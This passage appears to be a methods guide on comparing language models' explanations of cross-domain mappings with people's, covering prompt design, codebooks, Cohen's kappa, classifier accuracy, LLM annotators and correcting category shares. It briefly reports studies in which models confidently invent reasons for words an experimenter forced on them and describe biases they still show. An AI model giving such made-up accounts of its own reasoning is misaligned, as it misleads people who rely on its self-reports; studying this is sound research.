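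An experiment by Lindsey in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the cross-domain task. Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but forced the answer to be a randomly chosen word. When asked in the next message whether they had meant to say it, the models typically replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the internal pattern for the forced word while the model processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 said more often that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced answer had no such effect.

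This suggests that some models draw on their state from before they gave an answer when they judge whether it was theirs. It also shows that a model can write a confident reason for a word that an experimenter chose. Models would probably object less often in the cross-domain task, because a sensible human answer such as "drum" is harder to disown than a random word.

Having a model explain its own answers removes the false attribution, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence that models have special access to their own states is mixed. A model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than another model trained on the same behavior. But a model's judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did.

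### When to ask for the reason

A researcher can ask for the reason before the answer or after it. If the reason comes first, it can change the answer. For example, a model that first writes that thunder rumbles may answer "drum" when it would otherwise have said "cymbal". Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it, which is possible only when the explanation comes first. It has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes how the model decided, which is possible even when the explanation comes after the answer.

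Explanations that a model writes after answering do carry some information. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people and other models either the reasoning a model wrote before its answer or an explanation it wrote afterwards. Overall, this improved their predictions of the model's answers to related questions, though the size of the improvement depended on how the researchers constructed those questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reaches the same conclusion for both models' reasoning and the explanations they give to users. In both studies, the models explained their own answers.

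*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is more pessimistic about current models. Six of them tried to identify a young author's text, and the researchers then told them the correct answer and asked for their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and in the passages the researchers read, it used the word to describe its own reasoning. Yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. The researchers think such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer. One model's results are thin support for such a broad conclusion, but they do show that a model can describe a bias fluently and still have it.

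When a model is compared with people, it should give its reason after its answer, because Liu and Lupyan's participants gave all their answers before explaining any. Asking for both at once could also make the answers less accurate, since *From Plausible to Actionable* reports that accuracy can drop when a prompt requests an explanation or even adds "Please answer this question".

### The same conversation or a new one

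If the researcher asks for the reason in the same conversation, the model can still see its own answer. In a new conversation, the researcher has to tell the model what it said, which is much like supplying an answer. Lindsey's result is another reason to use the same conversation, since the model seems to use the state that preceded its answer.

The drawback is that models tend to keep an answer they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then gave it a chance to change its answer, usually after advice. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't.

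On easy questions about even numbers, the researchers sometimes displayed a wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model changed it 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the displayed answer. But cross-domain questions have no wrong answers to correct, so a model may well justify whatever answer it is shown.

### Guessing, length and style

Some of Liu and Lupyan's participants wrote "I was guessing". The models never did, and Yehudai and colleagues describe them as consistently trying to provide an explanation. But the prompt asked for "a clear explanation" and didn't mention guessing. It also presented the answer as the model's own, when often the model hadn't given that answer and the honest reply would have been to say so. The lack of admitted guesses therefore doesn't show that models always have a reason for their answers, or that they are unwilling to admit when they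 don't.

When a model has the option to write "I was guessing", repeated sampling can help check whether it was. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* describes a method that estimates a model's uncertainty by comparing its answers to the same question, with more similar answers indicating less uncertainty. If a model answers "drum" in 19 of 20 samples but writes that it was guessing, or names a different instrument each time but always gives a confident reason, its reports are doubtful.

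Models also tend to write longer explanations than people do. One person explained why Boston would be red with "red sox", while the models tended to write full sentences, sometimes several. On an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, the models' explanations scored 85.7% against one another and 83.6% against people's. Yehudai and colleagues suggest that length may explain the gap. A longer explanation can also include more than one link, such as both the noise of thunder and its force, which makes it harder to tell what kind of similarity the model is citing. Asking for one short sentence would make the models' explanations more like people's.

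### A recommended procedure

1. Ask each question in several wordings, each time in a new conversation, and request a one-word answer with no reasoning. Collect at least 20 samples per question. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and if the researcher can't switch this off, they should save it.
2. Score the answers against people's using a list of acceptable synonyms that the researcher draws up in advance. Include the baseline of always giving the domain's most common item.
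3. Ask for the reason in the same conversation, after the answer. Allow the model to say that it was guessing, and don't praise or challenge the answer.
4. In separate conversations, supply human answers and say that a person gave them. Report these explanations separately from the model's explanations of its own answers.
5. Supply some answers picked at random. If the model explains these as readily as the human answers, its willingness to give a reason means little.
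6. Have at least two people judge whether the explanations are sensible, with human and model explanations mixed together and no labels.

The opening question could be:

> If thunder were a musical instrument, which instrument would it be? Reply with the name of one instrument and nothing else.

Once the model has replied, the follow-up in the same conversation could be:

> Why did you give that answer? Reply in one short sentence. If you had no particular reason, write "I was guessing".

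For a human answer, in a new conversation:

> A person said that if thunder were a musical instrument, it would be a drum. Why might they have said that? Reply in one short sentence. If you can't think of a reason, write "I don't know".

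## Sorting free-text explanations into categories

Researchers have to decide what kind of similarity each written reason describes before they can calculate category shares. Liu and Lupyan had two raters do this. Yehudai and colleagues trained a program on the human-coded reasons to sort 4,800 model explanations.

### The codebook

A codebook is the written set of rules that raters follow. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on coding political events, describes these as measurement rules that define categories and the boundaries between them. Writing a codebook takes knowledge of the subject and repeated revision, and raters need training to apply it consistently.

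Rules for separating categories matter most where two definitions overlap. Yehudai and colleagues point out that many of the categories involve some kind of association. For example, sunny days and apples are associated, but the raters put that pair under "common mediator". Without a further rule, most of the reasons could be classed as word association, so Liu and Lupyan reserved that category for links that come from language.

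Under this rule, raters must judge how a link formed, which a written reason often doesn't reveal. "It reminds me of red China" is easy to place because it quotes a phrase. But if someone says that a farmer would be a cow because farmers keep cows, raters can only guess whether the person thought of a cow because farmers and cows occur together on farms or because the words "farmer" and "cow" occur together in text.

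Raters could give a reason several codes, but 93.5% of the human reasons had only one, and Yehudai and colleagues focused on those. Although this excludes few human reasons, a program trained on the single-code reasons gives every text exactly one label, even if the text mentions several links.

Codebooks also need a category for reasons that don't fit the others. Liu and Lupyan had seven categories, including one for guessing, and a separate code, zero, for reasons outside all seven. Someone who says that a cloudy day would be a pear because pears are their favorite fruit isn't guessing, but the codebook doesn't cover their reason. Yehudai and colleagues call the seventh category "Guessing (or Other)" in one place but count "other" separately in their results, so it is unclear which categories their program learned. Models never said they were guessing, so a model explanation that fails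 to connect the two items can only go in "other".

### Coding four explanations by hand

The table below applies the codebook to four explanations published by Yehudai and colleagues, one from a person and three from models. The codes are suggestions for illustration.

| Mapping | Reason, in brief | Likely code | Another defensible code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston is red (person) | "red sox" | Word association | Common mediator |
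| A truck is a beer (model) | Truck drivers may enjoy a beer on their breaks | Thematic association | Common mediator |
| Science is green (model) | Green symbolizes growth and life, and science includes botany | Common mediator | Abstract alignment |
| A football is a pineapple (model) | Both have an irregular shape and a hard, bumpy surface | Perceptual similarity | None |

"Red sox" could be a word association, because the team's name links Boston to the word "red", or a common mediator, because the team is a third thing connected to both the city and the color. Liu and Lupyan write that sports team colors often mediate the colors people choose for cities. Even more people said Boston would be green, presumably because of the Celtics basketball team. Raters would be more likely to code "Celtics" as a common mediator, because the name contains no color. Explanations from two people who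 both thought of a local team could therefore end up in different categories.

The truck explanation describes a situation, which suggests thematic association, but the driver is also a third thing that links trucks to beer. Almost any thematic link can be described this way, as when the game of fetch links a dog to a frisbee. A codebook could tell raters to choose thematic association when the explanation puts both items in one scene, and common mediator when it links each item separately to a third. Raters would still have to decide whether the truck is part of the scene in which its driver drinks the beer.

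The explanation for science includes several links, but common mediator is a better choice than abstract alignment because the explanation connects both green and science to the natural world. A rater might choose abstract alignment because growth is a general quality, but that category requires both items to share the quality, and the explanation includes no claim that science grows. A rater who reads quickly and notices the word "symbolizes" might well disagree.

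Only the football explanation is easy to categorize. Its word "hard" also appears on the soft/hard scale that Liu and Lupyan used to measure abstract dimensions, but here it clearly describes a surface.

### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of reasons to which two raters give the same code. Its weakness is that raters agree on some reasons by luck, especially when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters sort 100 reasons into three categories, with these invented results:

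| | Rater B: abstract | Rater B: perceptual | Rater B: word association | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: abstract** | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| **Rater A: perceptual** | 8 | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| **Rater A: word association** | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on the 40 + 20 + 14 = 74 reasons on the diagonal, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.74.

To find the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, we imagine that each rater keeps the same totals but assigns codes at random. Both would choose "abstract" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the reasons, "perceptual" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and "word association" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. These add up to 0.38. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a proportion of the most that was possible:

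κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.74 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose there are only two categories, and each rater chooses "abstract" 85% of the time. They would agree on 74.5% of the reasons by chance, so an observed agreement of 74% would give a kappa slightly below zero.

When Liu and Lupyan's raters first coded the reasons, their kappa was 0.62, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement. Yehudai and colleagues report this kappa together with a raw agreement of 61.5%. The two figures can't come from the same calculation, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can't exceed raw agreement. If both raters chose abstract alignment for 46.1% of the reasons, which is its share of the human data, they would agree on that category by chance 21% of the time. A raw agreement of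 61.5% would then give a kappa of at most 0.51.

The gap arises because Liu and Lupyan calculated kappa from yes/no decisions, treating each category as a separate question since a reason could have several codes. If one rater chooses perceptual similarity and the other chooses word association, they disagree on two questions but agree that the other five categories don't apply. Pooling the invented table's yes/no decisions raises raw agreement from 74% to 83% and kappa from 0.58 to 0.61. With seven categories and one code per reason, a raw agreement of 61.5% would give a pooled kappa of about 0.55. The rest of the gap may come from reasons with several codes.

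On the first pass, the raters chose the same category for 61.5% of the reasons. They then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on every response. Discussion corrects mistakes, such as forgetting a rule that separates two categories, and produces a single set of labels for others to use. But it doesn't show that another pair of raters would settle on the same labels, because raters can settle a close call in favor of whoever argues more confidently. A third person could test this by labeling a sample of responses without seeing the agreed labels.

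### Training a program to sort the reasons

Yehudai and colleagues first tried prompting language models to sort the explanations, with one example per category in the prompt, and compared the models' labels with human labels. The best model, Mistral-7B, matched the human labels 40.8% of the time. Labeling every explanation "abstract alignment" would have matched them 46.1% of the time.

They then used SetFit, a method for training a classifier (a program that assigns texts to categories) from a small number of labeled examples. It has these steps:

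1. Start with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers. Yehudai and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 that analyzes text and doesn't hold conversations.
2. Pair up the labeled examples. Some pairs come from the same category, such as two perceptual reasons, and others from different categories.
3. Adjust the encoder so that texts in the same category get similar lists of numbers and texts in different categories get dissimilar ones. This is called contrastive fine-tuning.
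4. Use the adjusted encoder to convert each example into numbers, and train a simple classifier to predict the category from them.
5. To sort a new text, encode it and let the classifier pick the most probable category.

Working with pairs gives the method many data points from few examples. The researchers used 32 examples from each category, 224 in total, which form 24,976 different pairs, 3,472 of them within the same category. They chose equal numbers of examples to avoid biasing the classifier toward common categories.

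The classifier was 60.1% accurate. The researchers judged this comparable to the raters' 61.5% and used the classifier on all the model explanations.

Removing equal numbers from each category also raised the share of abstract alignment among the reasons left for testing. The 224 training examples were about 16% of the data, so there were about 1,400 reasons in total. If 46.1% of them were abstract alignment, then about 52% of the remaining 1,176 were. Always answering "abstract alignment" would therefore have scored about 52%, only eight points below the classifier. The classifier is probably better than this lead suggests, since its training gave it no reason to favor the most common category. Still, its overall accuracy mostly reflects how well it does on abstract alignment and is a poor guide to how well it does on rare categories.

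The published counts include only 29 human explanations in the word association category, fewer than the 32 that the researchers needed for training. If those 29 include the training examples, the researchers had none left for testing. If they don't, the accuracy for this category is still based on just 29 texts. Either way, we can't be confident that the classifier recognizes word association.

### What "comparable to the raters" means

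Two raters agreed with each other 61.5% of the time before any discussion, while the classifier agreed with the labels treated as correct 60.1% of the time. It matters which labels these were, but Yehudai and colleagues don't say.

If the classifier was scored against the labels that the raters agreed on after discussion, its accuracy should be compared with how often each rater's first choice matched those labels. The raters initially agreed on 61.5% of the reasons, and presumably those labels were right. If they settled each of the other 38.5% by adopting one rater's choice, an average rater's first choices would match the final labels on 61.5% plus half of 38.5%, or about 81%, of the reasons. By this standard, the classifier does about 20 points worse than a person.

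If the classifier was scored against one rater's first-pass labels, 61.5% is the right comparison, and the classifier does about as well as the other rater. But the raters later changed many of those labels.

Even if the classifier were as accurate as a person, it might make different mistakes. When two careful raters disagree, it is usually about a difficult case, like the truck and the beer. A classifier might handle some of these cases well and still label "it sounds like a drum" as abstract alignment. To compare its mistakes with a person's, we would need to see which categories it confused with each other.

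### From people's reasons to models' reasons

The most important step in the sorting, applying the classifier to models' explanations, has the least evidence behind it. Yehudai and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on reasons that people wrote. They report no sample of model explanations that people had sorted into the seven categories, so we don't know how accurate the classifier was on models' explanations. Their only manual check of these was whether the explanations were sensible, which doesn't show whether the classifier put them in the right categories.

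A classifier trained on people's explanations will probably perform differently on models' explanations. Models' explanations are longer and can include material irrelevant to the category. The truck explanation, for example, begins by calling the mapping a humorous way of expressing an idea, which has nothing to do with trucks or beer. Models may also favor words like "symbolizes" and "represents" for any kind of link. If people used these words mostly in abstract reasons, the classifier could mistake a model's style for abstract alignment. This is a guess, but coding a hundred model explanations by hand would be enough to check it.

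The classifier may also have learned to recognize the questions instead of the reasons. The researchers don't mention keeping whole questions out of the training set, and unless they did, most questions probably appeared in both training and testing. A classifier could then learn, for example, that texts about the sun and orange are usually perceptual, without learning what makes a reason perceptual.

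This shortcut would help the classifier sort people's other reasons, but it could cause errors when sorting a model's, because the models were explaining people's answers to the same questions. If a model wrote that a sunny day is orange because both are cheerful, the classifier might still choose perceptual similarity because that is the usual human reason for this answer. The model would then look more like people than it is. Researchers could check for this shortcut by training the classifier on 60 of the questions and testing it on the other 15.

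### Language models as raters

Language models have improved greatly since Mistral-7B scored 40.8%, and researchers now often use them to sort text into categories. Most studies of how well this works come from political and social science, which use different categories for the same task.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three sets of political texts that people had already coded. It measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of texts given a label that belong to that category, and recall is the proportion of texts in the category that received the label. Suppose a classifier labels 100 explanations as abstract alignment and is right about 70 of them, while 90 explanations in total belong to that category. Its precision is 70% and its recall is 78%. F1 is 2 × precision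 × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.74 here. The scores below are averages over the categories, weighted by category size.

| Texts (number of categories) | Model | Category names only | Full codebook | Similar coded examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of US protests (8) | Mistral-7B | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.710 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.664 | 0.652 | 0.685 |
| Political violence in Pakistan (12) | Mistral-7B | 0.449 | 0.548 | 0.778 |
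| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.591 | 0.704 | 0.805 |
| Party platforms (49) | Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.404 | 0.555 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.443 | 0.485 | 0.610 |

Giving the models the codebook helped a lot with political violence but not with protests. For the last column, the researchers left the definitions out of the prompt and instead included the coded texts most similar to the one being categorized. This produced the best score in every row. Examples picked at random made performance worse, so it matters that the examples resemble the text.

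Most of the benefit comes from the labels on those neighboring texts. For political violence and party platforms, a simple program with no language model achieved 74–93% of the improvement by giving each text the most common label among its neighbors. A system can thus score well by copying the labels of similar texts, without applying any definition. The questions about the sun raise the same concern.

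Mishra and colleagues also tested directly whether the models followed the definitions. They moved each definition to a different category name, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". For protests, Mistral-7B chose the label that matched the new definitions 10.8% of the time and kept the original label 55.8% of the time. For party platforms, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%.

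Further training on coded examples, which is how Yehudai and colleagues improved their results, didn't solve this problem. It made models more likely to keep the original label in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. It reliably increased their use of the new definitions in only one combination, by about two points.

Swapping definitions is an artificial test. A model that ignores an instruction to call a rally a march may still apply the normal definitions reasonably well, and the researchers note that they changed the category names rather than the boundaries between categories. The result still matters for cross-domain explanations because several category names have everyday meanings that differ from the codebook's. In ordinary use, "word association" could describe most of the reasons people gave, so a model that relies on the name would overuse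 the category, however carefully the prompt distinguishes it from thematic association. Researchers can check for this by replacing the names with letters and counting how many labels change.

The choice of model and prompt can also change a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 coding tasks from published social science. They used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether UK Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the models' labels led to the same statistical conclusion as the human labels.

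Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from the smallest did so for about half. The error rate ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. The most common mistake was to miss a real difference between two groups of texts. Sorting explanations by kind of similarity seems closer to classifying frames than to detecting humor, though nobody in these studies tested it.

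By choosing among the models and a handful of prompts, the researchers could produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and could reverse the direction of a real difference in 68.3% of cases. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the variation in error that their analysis explained, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for the model's performance. The prompt therefore seems to matter little on average, but a researcher who tries several can still pick one that gives a convenient result.

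Agreement between human raters didn't correlate with the risk of a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues also started by removing texts on which annotators disagreed. Doing the same with cross-domain reasons would remove more than a third of them, including the hardest to classify, so the error rates for a full set could well be higher. However, error rates may have fallen since the study, because newer systems have overtaken its best models, which were GPT-4o and open models with around 70 billion parameters.

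Human labels helped considerably. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false positives (finding a difference that doesn't exist) was around 10%. Combining human and model labels without a statistical correction gave 30–40%. Corrections brought false positives down to the expected level, but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that people and models give similar reasons, because a missed difference would look like evidence that they do.

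### What to report

A study that sorts explanations should publish its codebook, including the boundary rules. Liu and Lupyan provided theirs in supplementary material, but many researchers don't. Most of the political science studies replicated in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had not published a codebook. The replicators had to reconstruct the codebooks from the articles, using GPT-5.5 to write drafts that they checked and revised.

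Two raters should also code a sample of the model explanations by hand, working separately before they compare their codes. If a classifier is right about 60% of the time, a random sample of 100 explanations is enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 is enough to estimate it to within about 5. A category that makes up 2% of the explanations will appear only about four times in a random sample of 200, so rare categories need extra coding. The raters can estimate the classifier's precision on a rare category by coding more of the explanations it put there, but to estimate recall they have to look for cases it missed.

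The report should give precision and recall for each category, separately for people's reasons and each model's. A single accuracy figure could hide that a classifier recognizes perceptual reasons in people's notes but misses them in a model's paragraphs. The report should also state which human labels counted as correct and how well the raters agreed before they discussed their choices.

The raters shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each explanation, which is hard to arrange if the models' explanations are much longer. Researchers can limit models to one short sentence and remove opening remarks. They can then ask the raters to guess who wrote each explanation. If the raters guess correctly much more than half the time in an evenly mixed sample, they were not blind to the source, and their expectations about how models reason could have influenced the categories they chose.

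If a language model sorts the explanations, researchers should choose the model and prompt before looking at the results. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination tried. For cross-domain explanations, a researcher could run three models with three prompts each and publish the share of explanations in each category for all nine combinations.

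## Comparing the model's category shares with people's

Yehudai and colleagues sorted the models' explanations and compared them with the reasons that Liu and Lupyan's participants had given. Their published counts convert to these percentages:

| Kind of reason | People | Llama-7B | Llama-13B | Llama-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract alignment | 53.1 | 55.2 | 63.3 | 48.4 | 42.4 |
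| Common mediator | 17.8 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 34.8 | 33.0 |
| Perceptual similarity | 15.5 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| Thematic association | 8.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| Other | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Word association | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Number of explanations | 1,241 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,289 | 1,111 |

In every column, abstract alignment is the largest category, common mediator the second and perceptual similarity the third. The researchers take this as a sign that models and people rely on comparable kinds of similarity. They add that the hypothesis "requires further evaluation", because the link between a model's explanations and its mappings is unclear. In the abstract they make a stronger claim, that the results suggest "that models represent concepts similarly to humans".

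Despite the shared order, some categories differ widely in frequency. Llama-70B cited a common mediator almost twice as often as people did, and a thematic association about a fifth as often. The classifier labeled only 16 of the 4,800 model explanations as word association, compared with about 112 at people's rate. The researchers suggest that models may be worse at reproducing uncommon behavior. The classifier may also have missed some word association explanations, since nobody checked how well it recognizes them in a model's writing.

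The human column leaves out people who said they were guessing, because no model did. This raises abstract alignment from 46.1% of all human reasons with a single code to 53.1%. The exclusion is defensible, since the prompt didn't offer models the option of guessing, but it makes the human and model columns look more alike.

In the last row of the table, each model should have 1,200 explanations, but Llama-70B has 89 too many and Mistral-7B has 89 too few. Since the errors cancel, the researchers probably counted 89 of Mistral-7B's explanations under Llama-70B. If so, Llama-70B's true share of common mediators is between 30% and 37%, still well above people's 18%.

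### Measuring the distance

Total variation distance puts the difference between two columns into one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TVD = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the model's share of category k and qₖ is people's. For Llama-7B, the six differences are 2.1, 10.9, 5.9, 5.1, 0.1 and 2.2 points, which add up to about 26. The distance is half of that, 13, because each explanation that changes category lowers one share and raises another. So 13 of every 100 explanations would have to change category for the shares to match.

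| | Llama-7B | Llama-13B | Llama-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people, in points | 13.1 | 14.8 | 16.9 | 15.2 |
| Distance if people's guesses count | 22.9 | 24.2 | 21.6 | 18.2 |

The second row treats the roughly 190 missing human reasons, nearly all of them presumably guesses, as a category that the models never used.

The models are 13 to 17 points from people, much closer than a model that used the six categories equally often, which would be 38 points away. The models are 8 to 21 points from one another, and Llama-13B is closer to people than to Mistral-7B. The most useful comparison would be between people and other people. If we split the participants at random into two halves and their reasons were independent, we would expect the halves to differ by about 4 points through chance alone, so the models differ from people by more than chance would explain.

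Much of the difference comes from common mediators, which every model cited more often than people did. For Llama-70B and Mistral-7B, this is the only category in which the model exceeds people, so it accounts for the whole distance. Models may cite mediators more often because they write full sentences, which have more room to mention a third thing. Llama-13B differs from people mostly by giving more abstract reasons.

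### Why 1,200 explanations count as fewer

A chi-square test is the standard way to check whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. It measures how far the actual counts are from those we would expect if the model and people had the same underlying shares. With six categories, a result above 11.1 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and comparing Llama-7B with people gives about 99.

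That figure is misleading because the test assumes that every explanation is independent evidence. The 1,200 explanations cover only 75 statements, 16 for each. If a model explains why thunder would be a drum four times in each of four wordings, most of the 16 explanations will probably mention sound. Together they provide very little evidence about how the model explains mappings in general.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If m explanations share a statement and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (always in the same category), the sample is effectively smaller by a factor of

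1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the factor for 16 explanations per statement is 8.5, so the 1,200 explanations carry as much information as 141 independent ones. The margin of error on Llama-7B's 55% for abstract alignment grows from about 3 points to about 8. Dividing the test score of 99 by the same factor gives about 12, which is barely significant. ρ is unknown, but researchers could calculate it from the sorted explanations.

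Human reasons have the same problem, since about 17 of them share each statement and each participant explained about 19 answers. The remedy is to resample whole statements:

1. Draw 75 statements at random from the 75, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each statement drawn, take all the human reasons and all the model's explanations.
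3. Calculate the category shares and the distance between them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the distances gives the interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method with scientific papers instead of statements. It resampled 82 whole papers 10,000 times to capture the variation between papers.

A distance can't be negative, and random noise tends to increase it, so the interval will stay above zero even if people and the model have identical underlying shares. Researchers should run the same procedure on two random halves of the participants to find out how much of the distance is noise. An interval for each category's difference avoids this problem, because a difference can be positive or negative.

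Resampling also shows that four models with the same top three categories are not four separate confirmations. All four explained the same 75 statements, and the same classifier sorted their explanations, so any quirk of the statements or the classifier would affect all of them.

### What sorting errors do to the shares

The classifier was about 60% accurate on people's reasons, and errors on this scale can distort the category shares. Suppose there are three categories, and the classifier labels 60% of the explanations in each one correctly and splits its errors evenly between the other two. If 50% of the explanations are truly abstract, it labels 60% of those as abstract, which is 30% of all explanations. It also mislabels 20% of the other half as abstract, which adds 10 percentage points. The observed abstract share is then 40% instead of 50%.

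| | Abstract | Perceptual | Word association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, true shares | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Group A, observed shares | 40 | 32 | 28 |
| Group B, true shares | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Group B, observed shares | 52 | 24 | 24 |

The groups differ by 30 points on abstract alignment, but after sorting they appear to differ by only 12, because random sorting errors push every set of shares toward an even split.

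In this simple case we can undo the damage. Each observed share is 20 plus 0.4 times the true share, so

true share = (observed share − 20) / 0.4

An observed 40% gives 50%, and an observed 52% gives 80%.

Yehudai and colleagues' comparison has a further complication, because raters sorted the people's reasons and the classifier sorted only the models'. Suppose people's true shares are those of group A, and the raters record them correctly. The classifier would record a model with the same true shares as 40/32/28, 10 points away from people. It would record a model with group B's very different shares as 52/24/24, only 6 points away, so that model would look more human than the one whose shares match people's.

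We therefore can't tell from the published distances whether the models are actually more or less than 13 to 17 points from people. An easy improvement would be to run the classifier on the human reasons too, leaving out those in its training set. If it makes the same mistakes on the human and model reasons, its errors can shrink a difference between them but can't create one.

The classifier's errors can't have been evenly spread across the wrong categories. With seven categories and 60% accuracy, evenly spread errors would give each category about 6.7% of the explanations that belong elsewhere, so every observed share would be at least 6.7%. But the models' observed shares for word association are all under 1%, which would imply an impossible true share of about −12% for Llama-7B. Correcting the classifier's counts therefore requires knowing which wrong categories it chooses most often.

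### Correcting the shares with measured error rates

Counting a classifier's labels to estimate category shares leads to errors so often that a research field is devoted to doing better. According to *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), researchers call the simple approach "classify and count" and the field "learning to quantify". We can expect simple counting to do worse when the texts to be sorted are less like the classifier's training texts.

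The easiest correction deals with one category at a time. Suppose we want the true share of abstract alignment, θ. We need two facts about the classifier: its sensitivity q₁, which is the proportion of abstract explanations that it labels abstract (the same as recall), and its specificity q₀, which is the proportion of other explanations that it correctly labels as something else. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. The classifier's abstract labels come partly from abstract explanations that it got right and partly from others that it got wrong, so the observed share p is

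p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, and it labels 55% of the explanations abstract, the estimated true share is (0.55 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.5, or 50%.

The denominator measures how much better than chance the classifier performs, so it is 0 for a classifier that guesses at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as the denominator approaches 0. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, for example, the denominator is 0.1. An observed share of 55% then gives a true share of 50%, but an observed share of 57% gives 70%, so two points of noise in the observed share change the result by 20 points.

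The formula can also give impossible results. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the classifier wrongly labeled about 3.2% of the negative cases as positive. When it labeled less than that percentage of all cases as positive, the formula gave a negative share, which the researchers set to zero.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows that rare categories are especially sensitive to wrong labels of this kind. If 2% of explanations are truly word associations and the classifier wrongly gives that label to 5% of the rest, the observed share will be at least 4.9%, even if the classifier misses every real case. The models' observed shares in Yehudai and colleagues' data are too small for this problem to have occurred, but the classifier could still have missed most of the real cases.

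To correct every category at once, researchers use a confusion matrix, a table showing how often each true category is labeled as each other category. Let cᵢⱼ be the proportion of explanations truly in category j that the classifier puts in category i. The observed share of category i is then

oᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ tⱼ

where tⱼ is the true share of category j. Each category supplies one equation, so researchers who have measured the matrix can solve for the true shares. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) traces the method back to at least the 1960s.

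The method works only if the classifier's error rates within each category are the same on the new texts as on the texts used to measure the matrix. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) states this condition, which allows the category shares to differ between the two sets. For cross-domain explanations, this means that the classifier must recognize a common-mediator reason as reliably when a model wrote it as when a person did.

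The classifier is unlikely to make errors at the same rates on models' explanations as on people's reasons, because models write so differently. Suppose there are only two categories, abstract alignment and common mediator. On people's reasons, the classifier labels 90% of the abstract ones abstract, but also 10% of the common mediators. On a model's explanations, it still labels 90% of the abstract ones abstract, but because of words like "symbolizes" it also labels 40% of the common mediators abstract. If 40% of the model's explanations are truly abstract, the classifier will label 0.9 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 60% of them abstract. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on people gives (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 62.5%, which is further from the true 40% than the uncorrected figure.

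Researchers using this method therefore need a separate matrix for each model, measured on that model's explanations. Even then, the correction can go wrong if the errors also depend on something else, such as the question. For instance, explanations for weather questions could be easier to sort than explanations for job questions.

### Correcting the shares with a hand-coded sample

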